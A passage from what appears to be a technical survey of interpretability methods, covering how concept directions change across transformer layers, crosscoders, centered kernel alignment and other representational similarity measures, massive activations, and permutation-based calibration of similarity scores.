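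This leaves re-encoding and addition. One way to test for re-encoding is to fit a map from the earlier layer to the later one on ordinary text, then check whether it carries over the directions of concepts left out of the fitting. The map has to do better than the identity map, which leaves every vector as it is. Restricting the map to rotations also helps, because a flexible map that predicts the later activations well will carry over everything, including class means and new content that the model computed from the old. If a single rotation works for many held-out concepts, the model has probably re-encoded them together, but concept-specific additions are more likely if each concept needs its own map.

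In the risk-taking study, each vector changed with depth, but the relations among the vectors were fairly stable. The types of method used to produce a pair of vectors explained 60% of the variation in their cosine, and relative depth explained only another 4.5%. We would expect this stability if the model re-encoded the vectors together, but also if later layers added similar content for similar vectors. It is therefore indirect evidence and doesn't show whether the model re-encoded them.

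Removing the earlier direction shows whether the later one depends on it. A researcher deletes the component along $v_a$ from the stream at the earlier layer, runs the remaining layers, and measures how well the classes separate at the later layer. If the separation disappears, the model was using the earlier direction to produce it; if it survives, the model computed the concept again from other information. Henry removed concept directions at the ends of regions and found that separation fell by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. But most of these layers were near the end of the model, so the result is weak evidence about whether the direction at the start of a region gives rise to the one at its end.

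Steering vectors allow a similar test in the other direction. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors separately at individual layers to improve reasoning. It then added a vector at one layer, measured the resulting shift in activations at a later layer, and compared that shift with the later layer's own steering vector. The cosine similarity fell quickly to nearly zero as the layers got farther apart. The earlier vector was therefore not turning into the later one, and the paper concludes that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. Concept directions might behave differently, since training can find any vector that improves performance, whether or not it corresponds to a concept.

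Adding the earlier vector directly at the later layer would show whether the remaining layers still respond to the old direction. This test needs the later layer's own vector as a control, because steering can fail there for unrelated reasons. When Gilg and colleagues steered each layer with its own probe direction, the effect was mostly in layers 17 to 26 and collapsed above layer 35, although probes could still read preferences at layer 59. They also replaced the activation of the token that ends the user's message with one from a prompt listing the same two tasks in reverse order. This reversed the model's choice more than half the time at layers 28 to 34 but had almost no effect at layer 35. The stable late direction therefore continues well past the layers where changing it affects the choice.

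### Comparing and averaging raw directions

Researchers disagree about whether directions from different layers are comparable. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that they are, because the residual stream is additive. Kocielnik and colleagues treat each layer as having its own frame and compare vectors only within a layer. Layers share the residual stream's axes, so the cosine between vectors from different layers is well defined, but a low value doesn't mean the vectors represent different concepts.

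Nguyen and colleagues built vectors to make models admit in their reasoning that they had seen a planted hint. They made a vector for each of four kinds of hint and used a probe to select its layer. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the vectors came from layers 12, 15 and 41 and had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. The fourth came from layer 7 and had slightly negative cosines with the rest. But when they made all four vectors at layer 24, using template responses, every cosine was between 0.81 and 0.94. The lower cosines in the first set therefore probably came from the difference in depth or method, not from the hints.

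Cosines far from zero also need careful interpretation. In the smaller Gemma-3 4B, two of these vectors, from layers 15 and 33, had a cosine of −0.84. This value is odd for vectors meant to have the same effect, and Nguyen and colleagues don't interpret it. Both vectors may lie mostly along a high-variance direction that persists through the model. The paper's baseline of random directions, which have a typical cosine of about 0.02, would not reveal this, but vectors matched to each layer's covariance might.

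The shared axes also exist only in the residual stream itself. A layer's internal neurons have no counterparts in the next layer, so comparing their coordinates is meaningless. Comparing activations recorded after normalisation is less of a problem, but each layer multiplies the coordinates by its own learned factors.

Averaging a vector over several layers before comparing it with another can hide a real relation. Kocielnik and colleagues report that comparing averaged vectors, instead of averaging the cosines from each layer, changed their results by a factor of about eight. They explain that the averages combine vectors that are nearly orthogonal to one another. This alone would not remove the relation. If two sets of unit vectors are related only within each layer and orthogonal across layers, the cosine between their averages equals the average within-layer cosine. (The averages do need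 rescaling to length 1. Without it, their dot product shrinks by a factor equal to the number of layers, which was eight or nine in each model here.)

Averaging over layers does remove most of the relation when each vector also has a constant part that the other lacks. Suppose half of each vector's squared length comes from a shared component that changes completely from layer to layer, and the other half from a constant component of its own. The cosine is 0.5 at every layer. Averaging over eight layers leaves the constant parts at full size but shrinks the shared part, so the cosine between the averages is only 0.11.

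### Matching features with crosscoders

Cosines and probes require a researcher to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of vectors and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, activates more or less strongly depending on the input, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it strongly. To follow features through a model, they can train one autoencoder per layer, then match latents between layers by their directions or by the inputs that activate them.

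*fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work of this kind found features with nearly the same direction over many consecutive layers. This can be consistent with the low cosines for whole concepts, because a difference between class means combines many features. Its direction can change when the mixture changes, even if each feature keeps its own direction. But matching by direction selects features whose direction barely changes and misses any that the model re-encodes in a different direction.

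A crosscoder avoids that restriction by learning one dictionary for all layers together. Barez and colleagues credit the method to Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024. With $x_\ell$ for the activation at layer *ℓ*, it calculates

$$z = \mathrm{Sparse}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell E_\ell^\top x_\ell + b\Big)\Big), \qquad \hat x_\ell = D_\ell z + b_\ell .$$

The matrices $E_\ell$ take input from the layers, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. In many versions, "Sparse" then keeps only the largest values. Each latent has a single strength in *z*, but its column in $D_\ell$ gives it a separate vector at each layer. Training minimises the squared error between $x_\ell$ and $\hat x_\ell$, summed over layers. A latent can therefore represent a feature whose direction changes completely between layers, as long as one strength describes it at every layer.

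Crosscoders are built on the assumption that the layers have something in common. The standard form also reads all layers before rebuilding any of them, so information from layer 20 can help rebuild layer 5. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this type acausal, in contrast to causal crosscoders, which predict later layers from earlier ones. In an acausal crosscoder, a large vector for a latent at layer 5 therefore doesn't prove that layer 5 contains enough information to compute that latent.

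Demou and colleagues tested how many layers each latent uses. They trained crosscoders on eight layers of four models, the largest being Gemma2-2B. Judged by vector length, the latents were spread over more than seven of the eight layers. The researchers then zeroed the input from one layer at a time and measured how much each latent's strength changed. By this measure, the average latent depended on about two layers. The training objective scores the reconstruction of each layer separately, so it doesn't reward a latent for reading from several.

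A feature may be present at layers it depends on only weakly, because the residual stream carries content forward. The same information may be available at all eight layers while the crosscoder reads it from only one. The vector lengths and the effect of removing a layer measure different things, and neither is enough to establish that a feature is present at every layer.

Demou and colleagues modified the crosscoder so that layers shared parameters, and they randomly blanked out some layers' inputs during training while still requiring it to reconstruct every layer. Latents then depended on roughly twice as many layers, but blanking inputs directly encourages this, so the increase is weak evidence about the models. Reconstruction error also fell by 25% to 50%, and average scores on probing tasks rose by 10 to 30 points. These results are more informative, because they show that the shared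 structure helped to predict the activations and made concepts easier to read, which would be surprising if the layers had little in common.

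## Centered kernel alignment and related measures, step by step

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most popular similarity measures for neural networks, compares how two models arrange the same inputs, so it works even when their coordinates don't correspond. It combines every direction of the activation space into one number and gives far more weight to directions with high variance, so two models can score 0.98 even if their directions for a particular concept are unrelated.

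### Building the score

Suppose two models process the same *n* texts. The matrix *X* holds the first model's activations, one row per text, and *Y* holds the second model's. First, subtract from every column its own mean, so that each coordinate averages zero over the texts. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) then compute linear CKA, the version most researchers use:

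$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Apart from a constant factor, each entry of $X^\top Y$ is the covariance between one coordinate of the first model and one of the second. The numerator is the sum of the squares of these covariances. The denominator rescales the result so that a representation compared with itself scores 1. The score is 0 when no coordinate of one model correlates with any coordinate of the other.

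The same number also comes from comparing texts with each other instead of coordinates. Let $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Both are tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, and entry (*i*, *j*) is the dot product between the activations for texts *i* and *j*. Because $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)$,

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

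CKA is therefore the cosine between two similarity tables, each read as one long list of numbers. Rotating or reflecting the activations doesn't change the score, because dot products stay the same. Adding a constant shift has no effect because centring removes it, and multiplying all activations by the same number has no effect because the factor cancels out. Stretching one direction more than the others does change the score.

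The "kernel" is the function that measures similarity between two inputs, here the dot product. A common alternative is the RBF kernel, whose value shrinks as the distance between inputs grows, at a rate set by a bandwidth. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) cites a proof that the two versions of CKA become equivalent as the bandwidth increases. Switching to an RBF kernel therefore changes little unless the bandwidth is small.

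### Four phrases by hand

Model A from the earlier example gave "The boy", "The boys", "The teacher" and "The teachers" the activations (1, 1, 2), (5, 1, 2), (1, 4, 2) and (5, 4, 2). Their mean is (3, 2.5, 2), and subtracting it leaves

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}-2&-1.5&0\\2&-1.5&0\\-2&1.5&0\\2&1.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $X^\top X$ has 16, 9 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt{16^2+9^2}$, or about 18.36. Model B is a rotated copy of model A, so it has the same similarity table and its CKA with model A is 1, although the cosine between the two models' plural directions was 0.

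Model C is model A with the second coordinate multiplied by ten. After centring, that coordinate is −15 or 15, the diagonal of $Y^\top Y$ is 16, 900 and 0, and its norm is 900.14. The diagonal of $X^\top Y$ is 16, 90 and 0, and the squares add up to 8,356. Therefore

$$\text{CKA}(A,C)=\frac{8{,}356}{18.36\times 900.14}=0.51.$$

The similarity tables give the same result. The row for "The boy" is (6.25, −1.75, 1.75, −6.25) in model A and (229, 221, −221, −229) in model C. Multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 2,089. Each of the other three rows also gives 2,089, so the total is 8,356.

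A model that keeps only the first coordinate of model A encodes grammatical number but gives "The boy" and "The teacher" identical activations. Its CKA with model A is 16/18.36, or 0.87. A model that keeps only the second coordinate encodes the nouns but not their number, and its CKA with model A is 0.49. Model C has all of model A's information, yet it scores far below the model that encodes only number and about the same as the model that encodes only the nouns.

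### What the other measures ignore

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first model's coordinates and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible over the texts. It then finds the most strongly correlated pair of sums that is uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The score used here is the mean of the squared correlations. SVCCA first discards the lowest-variance directions in each model, keeping enough to explain, say, 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA to the directions it kept.

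Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, makes a table of distances between inputs for each model and correlates the two tables. Procrustes distance centres both sets of activations and scales each to a total squared length of 1. It then rotates or reflects one set to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the remaining squared differences. The result is 0 for a perfect fit and at most 2.

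Mutual nearest neighbours measures the share of each input's *k* nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid of this measure and CKA that restricts CKA's sums to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models.

The table compares model A with model C and with the two models that kept only one coordinate.

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | Model C | Number only | Nouns only |
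|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, shift | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA (99%) | As for CKA, plus linear maps that don't alter which directions it keeps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of distances | As for CKA | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is best) | As for CKA | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Nearest neighbours (*k* = 1) | Anything that preserves the neighbour lists | 0 | 1 | 0 |

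CCA gives 1 in the last two columns because it divides by the smaller number of dimensions, and everything in the smaller model is also in model A. The details of a method also affect its scores. For example, correlating the ranks of the distances instead of the distances raises model C's score from 0.01 to 0.5.

### Why CKA changes when a direction is stretched

One argument for using a measure that ignores every invertible linear map, as CCA does, is that models A and C have the same information and later layers could easily undo the stretching. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure is useless when there are at least as many dimensions as inputs.

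Take three texts and a model of width three or more, and suppose that the three activations are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. A linear map can carry them to any three vectors. If those three are also independent, the map can be invertible. Some invertible matrix *M* therefore turns the first model's activations *X* into the second model's activations *Y*, no matter what the second model has learned. A measure *s* that ignores such maps must then give

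$$s(X,Z)=s(XM,Z)=s(Y,Z)$$

for any third representation *Z*. It gives *X* and *Y* the same score, even if one of them consists of random numbers.

Concept studies often use fewer inputs than the model has dimensions. With 500 sentences, about as many as Henry used for each concept, and two models of width 4,096, the CCA score will almost always be 1. SVCCA partly avoids this problem by discarding some directions, but its score then depends on how many it keeps.

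Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the relative variance of different directions is informative. Gradient descent first learns along the directions of greatest variance, and separately trained networks tend to have similar high-variance directions. CCA doesn't account for these differences in variance, so it gives the same score to two networks that match only in their highest-variance directions as to two that match only in their lowest-variance ones.

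"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. The test was whether each layer's most similar layer in another network was the one in the same position. With CKA, it was 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for the versions of CCA and SVCCA. On transformers trained for translation, every measure did reasonably well, and mean squared CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

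Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, accept the theorem but point out that it does not apply when inputs outnumber dimensions. They see no reason to rule out a measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps in those cases. This seems right if the question is whether two models contain the same information, though CKA is better suited to testing whether they arrange it in the same way.

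### Why one score cannot locate a concept

Principal components describe a representation as a set of uncorrelated directions, ordered by variance. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the first model's *i*-th component, $\mu_j$ the variance of the second model's *j*-th, and $r_{ij}$ the correlation between the two over the inputs. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA equals

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

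A direction that both models share, with the same variance in each, contributes in proportion to the square of its variance, so a direction with a tenth of another's variance contributes a hundredth as much.

Suppose two models share ten directions of variance 1. Each also has a direction for some concept, with variance 0.5, and these two directions are uncorrelated with each other and with everything else. Then

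$$\text{CKA}=\frac{10\times 1^2}{10\times 1^2+0.5^2}=\frac{10}{10.25}=0.976.$$

If the concept directions matched perfectly, the score would be 1, so the concept can change it by at most 0.024. The score would also be 0.976 if all eleven directions matched with a correlation of 0.988, so it can't be used to distinguish a missing concept from a little noise in every direction.

The problem is worse when one direction dominates. If two models share one direction of variance 100 and each has 50 unshared directions of variance 1,

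$$\text{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{100^2+50\times 1^2}=\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}050}=0.995.$$

A third of each model's variance is unshared, since 50 is a third of 150. With few inputs, chance correlations push the CKA score even higher. Mean squared CCA, which counts all directions equally, is 1/51, or 0.02. Procrustes distance is 0.67, twice the unshared fraction of the variance, compared with 0.095 in the first example. It grows in proportion to the unshared variance, whereas CKA uses squared variances.

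Ding, Denain and Steinhardt found the same pattern in BERT in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest, and compared what remained with the original. They counted the change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. They also trained probes to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

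| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at first) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

At CKA's threshold, only about 23 of the 768 components remained, and the probe had lost most of its advantage over guessing. Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the activations, responded soonest, but it was also very sensitive to the random seed. By this measure, the seventh layers of two copies of BERT were less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer within one copy. CKA was much less sensitive to the seed. Procrustes distance did consistently well in the study's tests on layer depth and deleted components. But in one set of tests, none of the measures predicted differences in accuracy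 on unfamiliar kinds of data better than chance.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that CKA and CCA both measure overlap only coarsely and don't identify the features that two models share. Finding those features requires a method that examines directions or concepts individually.

### Agreement on broad categories

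The second example above also describes two models that agree only on which of two categories an input belongs to. The direction separating the categories has variance 100, and the other 50 directions represent differences within each category. The models' CKA is 0.995 on a mixture of both categories and 0 on inputs from either category alone.

The general argument, given in *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, a 2026 competition entry, splits the activations into *X* = *M* + *W*. Each row of *M* is the mean for that input's category, and *W* contains the deviations from those means. The similarity table is then

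$$XX^\top=MM^\top+MW^\top+WM^\top+WW^\top.$$

If the categories lie far apart, the first term dominates, and models that separate the same categories share much of it. If all the inputs come from one category, the rows of *M* are identical, so centring removes them and leaves only $WW^\top$.

The entry won one track of the Re-Align Challenge at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Contestants had to choose 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would have the lowest average CKA. The winning set contained only dogs and their wild relatives, and lowered the average to 0.446. An algorithm also searched 6,250 candidate images for those that lowered CKA the most, so the 0.446 average doesn't isolate the effect of using one category.

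*Dogs aren't Cars*, the 2026 workshop paper based on this work, concludes that on varied images CKA measures shared competence at the task more than shared representation. It also says that restricting the images to dogs removes the categorical signal entirely. That seems too strong, because differences between breeds remain after differences such as dog versus car are gone. The dogs came from 118 breeds, and the standard ImageNet training set treats each breed as a separate category.

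In the other track, entrants looked for the 20 models with the highest average CKA. The winning entry, *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, found a group of small convolutional networks that scored 0.759. The winning entrants had expected vision transformers to win, but the transformers scored much lower in preliminary tests. The entrants suggest that small networks have little capacity for anything beyond the categories the task requires. This is plausible, but testing it would require measuring how well the small networks agree within categories.

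The formula works the same way for text. If a set of inputs mixes computer code, French and recipes, two language models could score highly because both separate those three kinds of text. Whether they represent grammatical number similarly within the recipes might have almost no effect on the score.

Representational similarity analysis has a related weakness. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic et al., 2024) reports high scores between systems that classified objects in qualitatively different ways. This can happen when the two systems use different features that group the images in much the same way.

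### Changing CKA without changing what a network does

CKA can also be low for two networks that behave almost identically. Davari and colleagues took two copies of a representation and moved some of the inputs in one copy in a single direction. The move doesn't affect the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction. But as the distance grows, CKA between the copies approaches a limit that is often close to zero.

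Suppose only one input out of *n* moves, and that it started at a typical distance from the mean. Their theorem then gives a limit of

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}}{n-1},$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimension defined earlier. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 20, the limit is 0.0004, although 9,999 of the inputs are exactly where they were.

Davari and colleagues tested this on an image classifier by moving all the activations for one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell quickly towards 0, while a single linear classifier still classified both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for a single image also lowered the score, but the distance had to be much larger. Mutual nearest neighbours would hardly change in the first case, because most inputs have their nearest neighbours in their own class.

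They also retrained a classifier to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. The original network was 85.9% accurate, compared with 85.5% when CKA between all layers was made as high as possible and 85.4% when it was made as low as possible. A version trained so that its grid of scores resembled a Christmas tree was also 85.5% accurate. In the high-CKA version, training had moved a group of images from one class away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

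These networks were trained directly to change their scores, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has a similar effect. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never involve such changes and that they don't mean to discredit CKA or the studies that use it. But their results show that we can't infer from the score alone that two networks behave alike or differently.

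### Very large activations in language models

Language models often produce the kind of outlier CKA is most sensitive to. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their size hardly depends on the text. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced them to a single coordinate in the input to one layer. When that coordinate's value passes a threshold, the layer's output contains massive activations.

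The sizes vary widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers.

Suppose that one token in a thousand has the value 1,000 at some coordinate in both models and that the other tokens have values near 0. The variance of that coordinate is then about 1,000. If each model also has 100 unshared directions of variance 1, CKA is 1,000²/(1,000² + 100), or 0.9999, even though the models share only the large value on those rare tokens. If every token had the same large value, centring would remove it. A comparison that uses only the last token of each text may therefore avoid the problem, whereas one that uses all tokens probably won't.

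Averaging over tokens doesn't help. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaged activations had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for practically any two words, including random pairs, because one early token dominated the average. The researchers therefore excluded the first position. Some models also have outlier dimensions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes these from massive activations because outlier dimensions take extreme values for most inputs. Excluding a few tokens would therefore not remove them.

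In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) show how much this can affect a comparison between models. They were training Qwen3-1.7B-Base to imitate Qwen3-4B and wanted to know which layers corresponded. Before training, CKA between the two models' middle layers was as high as 0.99, although the small model solved 24.5% of a set of mathematics problems and the large one 82.9%. The difference in accuracy doesn't prove that the score was misleading, since it could come from later layers. But the scores were nearly useless for matching layers, because layer 6 of the large model was the best match for every one of the small model's layers 1 to 15.

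In both models, the largest coordinate was about 50 times as large as the median. When Yang and colleagues removed the largest 1% of coordinates from each model, the best matches moved closer to layers at the same relative depth. CKA between the last layers was only 0.38. These coordinates still matter to the models, because when the researchers left them out of the activations that the small model learned to imitate, its final accuracy fell from 11.3% to 5.6%. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that massive activations act as constants the model relies on.

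### Where CKA works well

CKA works well for a narrower purpose, testing whether two representations have the same large-scale arrangement of these inputs. According to *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a high score indicates that two models organise tokens similarly even if their individual neurons are not comparable, but it doesn't identify the features they share. For some purposes, the large-scale arrangement is enough. *xKV* (2025), for example, uses CKA in work on compressing the data that a language model stores about earlier tokens. A high score between two layers means that their dominant directions vary together across tokens, so the layers can share part of the compressed data.

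CKA also does well in tests with known answers. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes simulations in which researchers generated data from one network and used CKA to rank candidate networks by similarity to it. CKA ranked the true network first when it was among the candidates. When it was not, CKA was poor at distinguishing data from a convolutional network from data from a transformer. The simulations had no measurement noise, which makes the task easier.

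Islam and colleagues compared CKA with their own measure, which uses nearest neighbours, on a benchmark of six tests. One test checks whether similarity falls as the distance between layers increases. Their measure was the best for image models, but CKA was clearly the best for language models. The language models were BERT and ALBERT, so the result may not hold for larger and more recent ones.

Several adjustments can make a score more informative. Davari and colleagues recommend using more than one measure. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports CKA, mutual nearest neighbours and SVCCA for the same 14 language models. Another option is to remove dominant directions. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five highest-variance coordinates before computing CKA. In the example with one shared direction of variance 100, removing it would lower the score from 0.995 to 0.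 But in the example with ten shared directions, removing one would lower it only from 0.976 to 0.973, and the missing concept would still be hidden.

CKA is more useful for studying a particular concept when the inputs differ mainly in that concept, or when the mean of each activation's category is subtracted from it. In both models A and C, subtracting each noun's mean leaves −2 for the singular and 2 for the plural. CKA then rises from 0.51 to 1 because the stretched noun direction no longer affects the comparison.

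That score of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because any model that shifts both nouns by the same vector to form the plural would also score 1. Averaging the singular phrases and the plural phrases separately leaves only two points. After centring, these are always opposite each other and equally far from zero, so every pair of models scores 1 as long as the two means differ. CKA on class means therefore can't show whether two models represent a yes-or-no concept similarly. It needs a concept with more values, such as the days of the week, or a set of several concepts whose relative positions can differ between models.

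## Testing a similarity score against chance

A CKA score of 0.8 can mean that two models arrange texts in much the same way, or that the models are wide and the researcher used too few texts. Even unrelated activations score above 0, and their score rises with the width of the models and the number of layers compared. To measure this chance level directly with a permutation null, the researcher shuffles which texts are paired, recalculates the score, and repeats this a few hundred times.

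### Why unrelated activations score above zero

Suppose the activations $X$ and $Y$ of two models of width *d* are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and a researcher computes CKA between them on *n* texts. Each entry of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of *n* products that each average 0. The sum also averages 0, but CKA squares it, and the square averages *n*. The matrix has *d*² entries, so the numerator is about *nd*².

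The denominator contains the norm of $X^\top X$. Its *d* diagonal entries are each about *n*, so their squares add up to *dn*². The other entries behave like those of $X^\top Y$, and their squares add up to about *d*²*n*. The squared norm is therefore about *nd*(*n* + *d*). The same holds for *Y*, so the product of the two norms is also *nd*(*n* + *d*), and

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

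On 1,024 texts, two models of width 4,096 with nothing in common score 4,096/5,120, or 0.8. Lowering this chance level to 0.05 would take about 78,000 texts.

The 0.8 comes from the diagonals of the similarity tables. A text's dot product with itself is about 4,096, while its dot product with another text is typically around 64 or −64, so the diagonal accounts for 80% of each table's sum of squares. A text has a large dot product with itself in every model, so the two diagonals match no matter what the models have learned.

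*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) approximates the chance score for two models of different widths with a formula equivalent to the geometric mean of each model's own chance level. With 1,024 texts, two models of width 768 score 0.43 by chance, while a model of width 768 and one of width 4,096 score 0.59. A plot of CKA against model size can therefore slope upwards even if the models are unrelated.

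Width also inflates the score when the models have something in common. If each coordinate of one model has a correlation of 0.5 with the matching coordinate of the other, the true CKA is 0.25. With 1,024 texts and a width of 4,096, the measured score is about 0.85, only slightly above chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that in a case like this the score approaches 1 as width grows with the number of inputs fixed, however weak the true similarity is.

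Real activations, unlike white noise, can have uneven variance. The same derivation then gives $d_{\text{eff}}/(n+d_{\text{eff}})$, with the effective dimension in place of the width. For an effective dimension of 20 and 1,024 texts, the chance level is only 0.02, about a fortieth of the white-noise figure. For subspace overlap, however, uneven variance raises the chance level. This formula still assumes that no text has extreme activations, which is often false for language models, so researchers need to measure the chance level on their own data.

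Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths from the same family, using the same 1,024 images each time. The score needed to beat chance rose with the combined width of the two models (r = 0.88).

Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level. If two representations are unrelated, an input's *k* neighbours in the second are a random choice from the other *n* − 1 inputs. Each of its neighbours in the first is therefore among them with probability *k*/(*n* − 1), which is also the expected score. For ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is 0.0098. The chance level doesn't depend on width, because the measure uses only which inputs are neighbours.

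### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonals cause the inflation, one remedy is to leave them out. Debiased CKA sets the diagonal of each similarity table to zero and then centres the table with a corrected formula. For two different texts *i* and *j*,

$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{r_i+r_j}{n-2}+\frac{t}{(n-1)(n-2)},$$

where $r_i$ is the sum of row *i* and *t* is the sum of the whole table. The diagonal stays at zero. The score is the cosine between the two corrected tables. For unrelated models the numerator averages 0, so individual scores can be slightly negative.

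Kornblith and colleagues added this version to a later edition of their paper, but many researchers kept using the original. Murphy and colleagues show that ordinary CKA can mislead in comparisons between image classifiers and human brains. Their brain data included fMRI scans, which track blood flow, of three people looking at 720 images. When they shuffled the images so that the scans no longer matched the classifier's inputs, ordinary CKA fell only slightly. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, it didn't fall at all.

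Debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled data and for random numbers. It was small but positive for correctly matched fMRI scans, and it reproduced a known pattern in which early visual areas resemble a classifier's early layers and later areas resemble its later layers. It showed no similarity for the magnetic recordings, so their ordinary CKA score was entirely inflation.

### Taking the best of many layer pairs

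Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This search gives deeper models higher scores by chance alone, because they have more pairs to compare. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs, and two 32-layer models give 1,024. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for the 12-layer models and about 3.2 for the 32-layer models.

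Debiasing doesn't solve this problem, because debiased scores still vary around zero and the search picks out the largest. Testing each pair separately at the 5% level doesn't help either, because about 51 of 1,024 unrelated pairs would pass.

Scores at neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the inflation is smaller than these figures suggest, but it doesn't disappear. Gröger and colleagues built pairs of artificial models from random numbers, with eight times as many dimensions as inputs. The highest CKA across layer pairs was greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Some inflation remained even when they corrected each pair's score for chance before taking the maximum.

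### Calibration step by step

The method that Gröger and colleagues propose corrects for width and layer search together. It works with any similarity measure.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the statistic to be reported, such as the maximum. Call it *T*.
2. Put the second model's texts in a random order, using the same order for all of its layers.
3. Recompute every layer pair and take the maximum again.
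4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Sort the shuffled maxima together with *T* and find the value that marks the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values. Call it *τ*.
6. Report 0 if *T* is no higher than *τ*. Otherwise report

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

The rescaling keeps a perfect score at 1 and moves the threshold to 0. In the earlier example, a true similarity of 0.25 produced a measured score of 0.85. If the threshold is 0.81, the calibrated score is 0.04/0.19, or 0.21. This is slightly below the true similarity because the threshold is slightly above the average chance score.

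Step 2 uses the same shuffled order for all layers because a chance match at layer 10 tends to recur at layer 11. Shuffling each layer separately would remove this dependence. The 1,024 pairs would then have more independent chances of a high score than in the real data, so the threshold would be too high.

The same shuffles also give a *p*-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled maxima that reach *T*, divided by one plus the number of shuffles. With 500 shuffles, it can't be lower than 1/501, or about 0.002. The *p*-value measures how strong the evidence is that the models are related at all, while the calibrated score measures how similar they are beyond chance. The procedure takes little computing time for CKA and nearest neighbours, because each shuffle only rearranges tables already calculated.

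Calibrated CKA agrees closely with debiased CKA in simulations with a single pair of layers. Calibration also applies to layer search and to measures that have no debiased version.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

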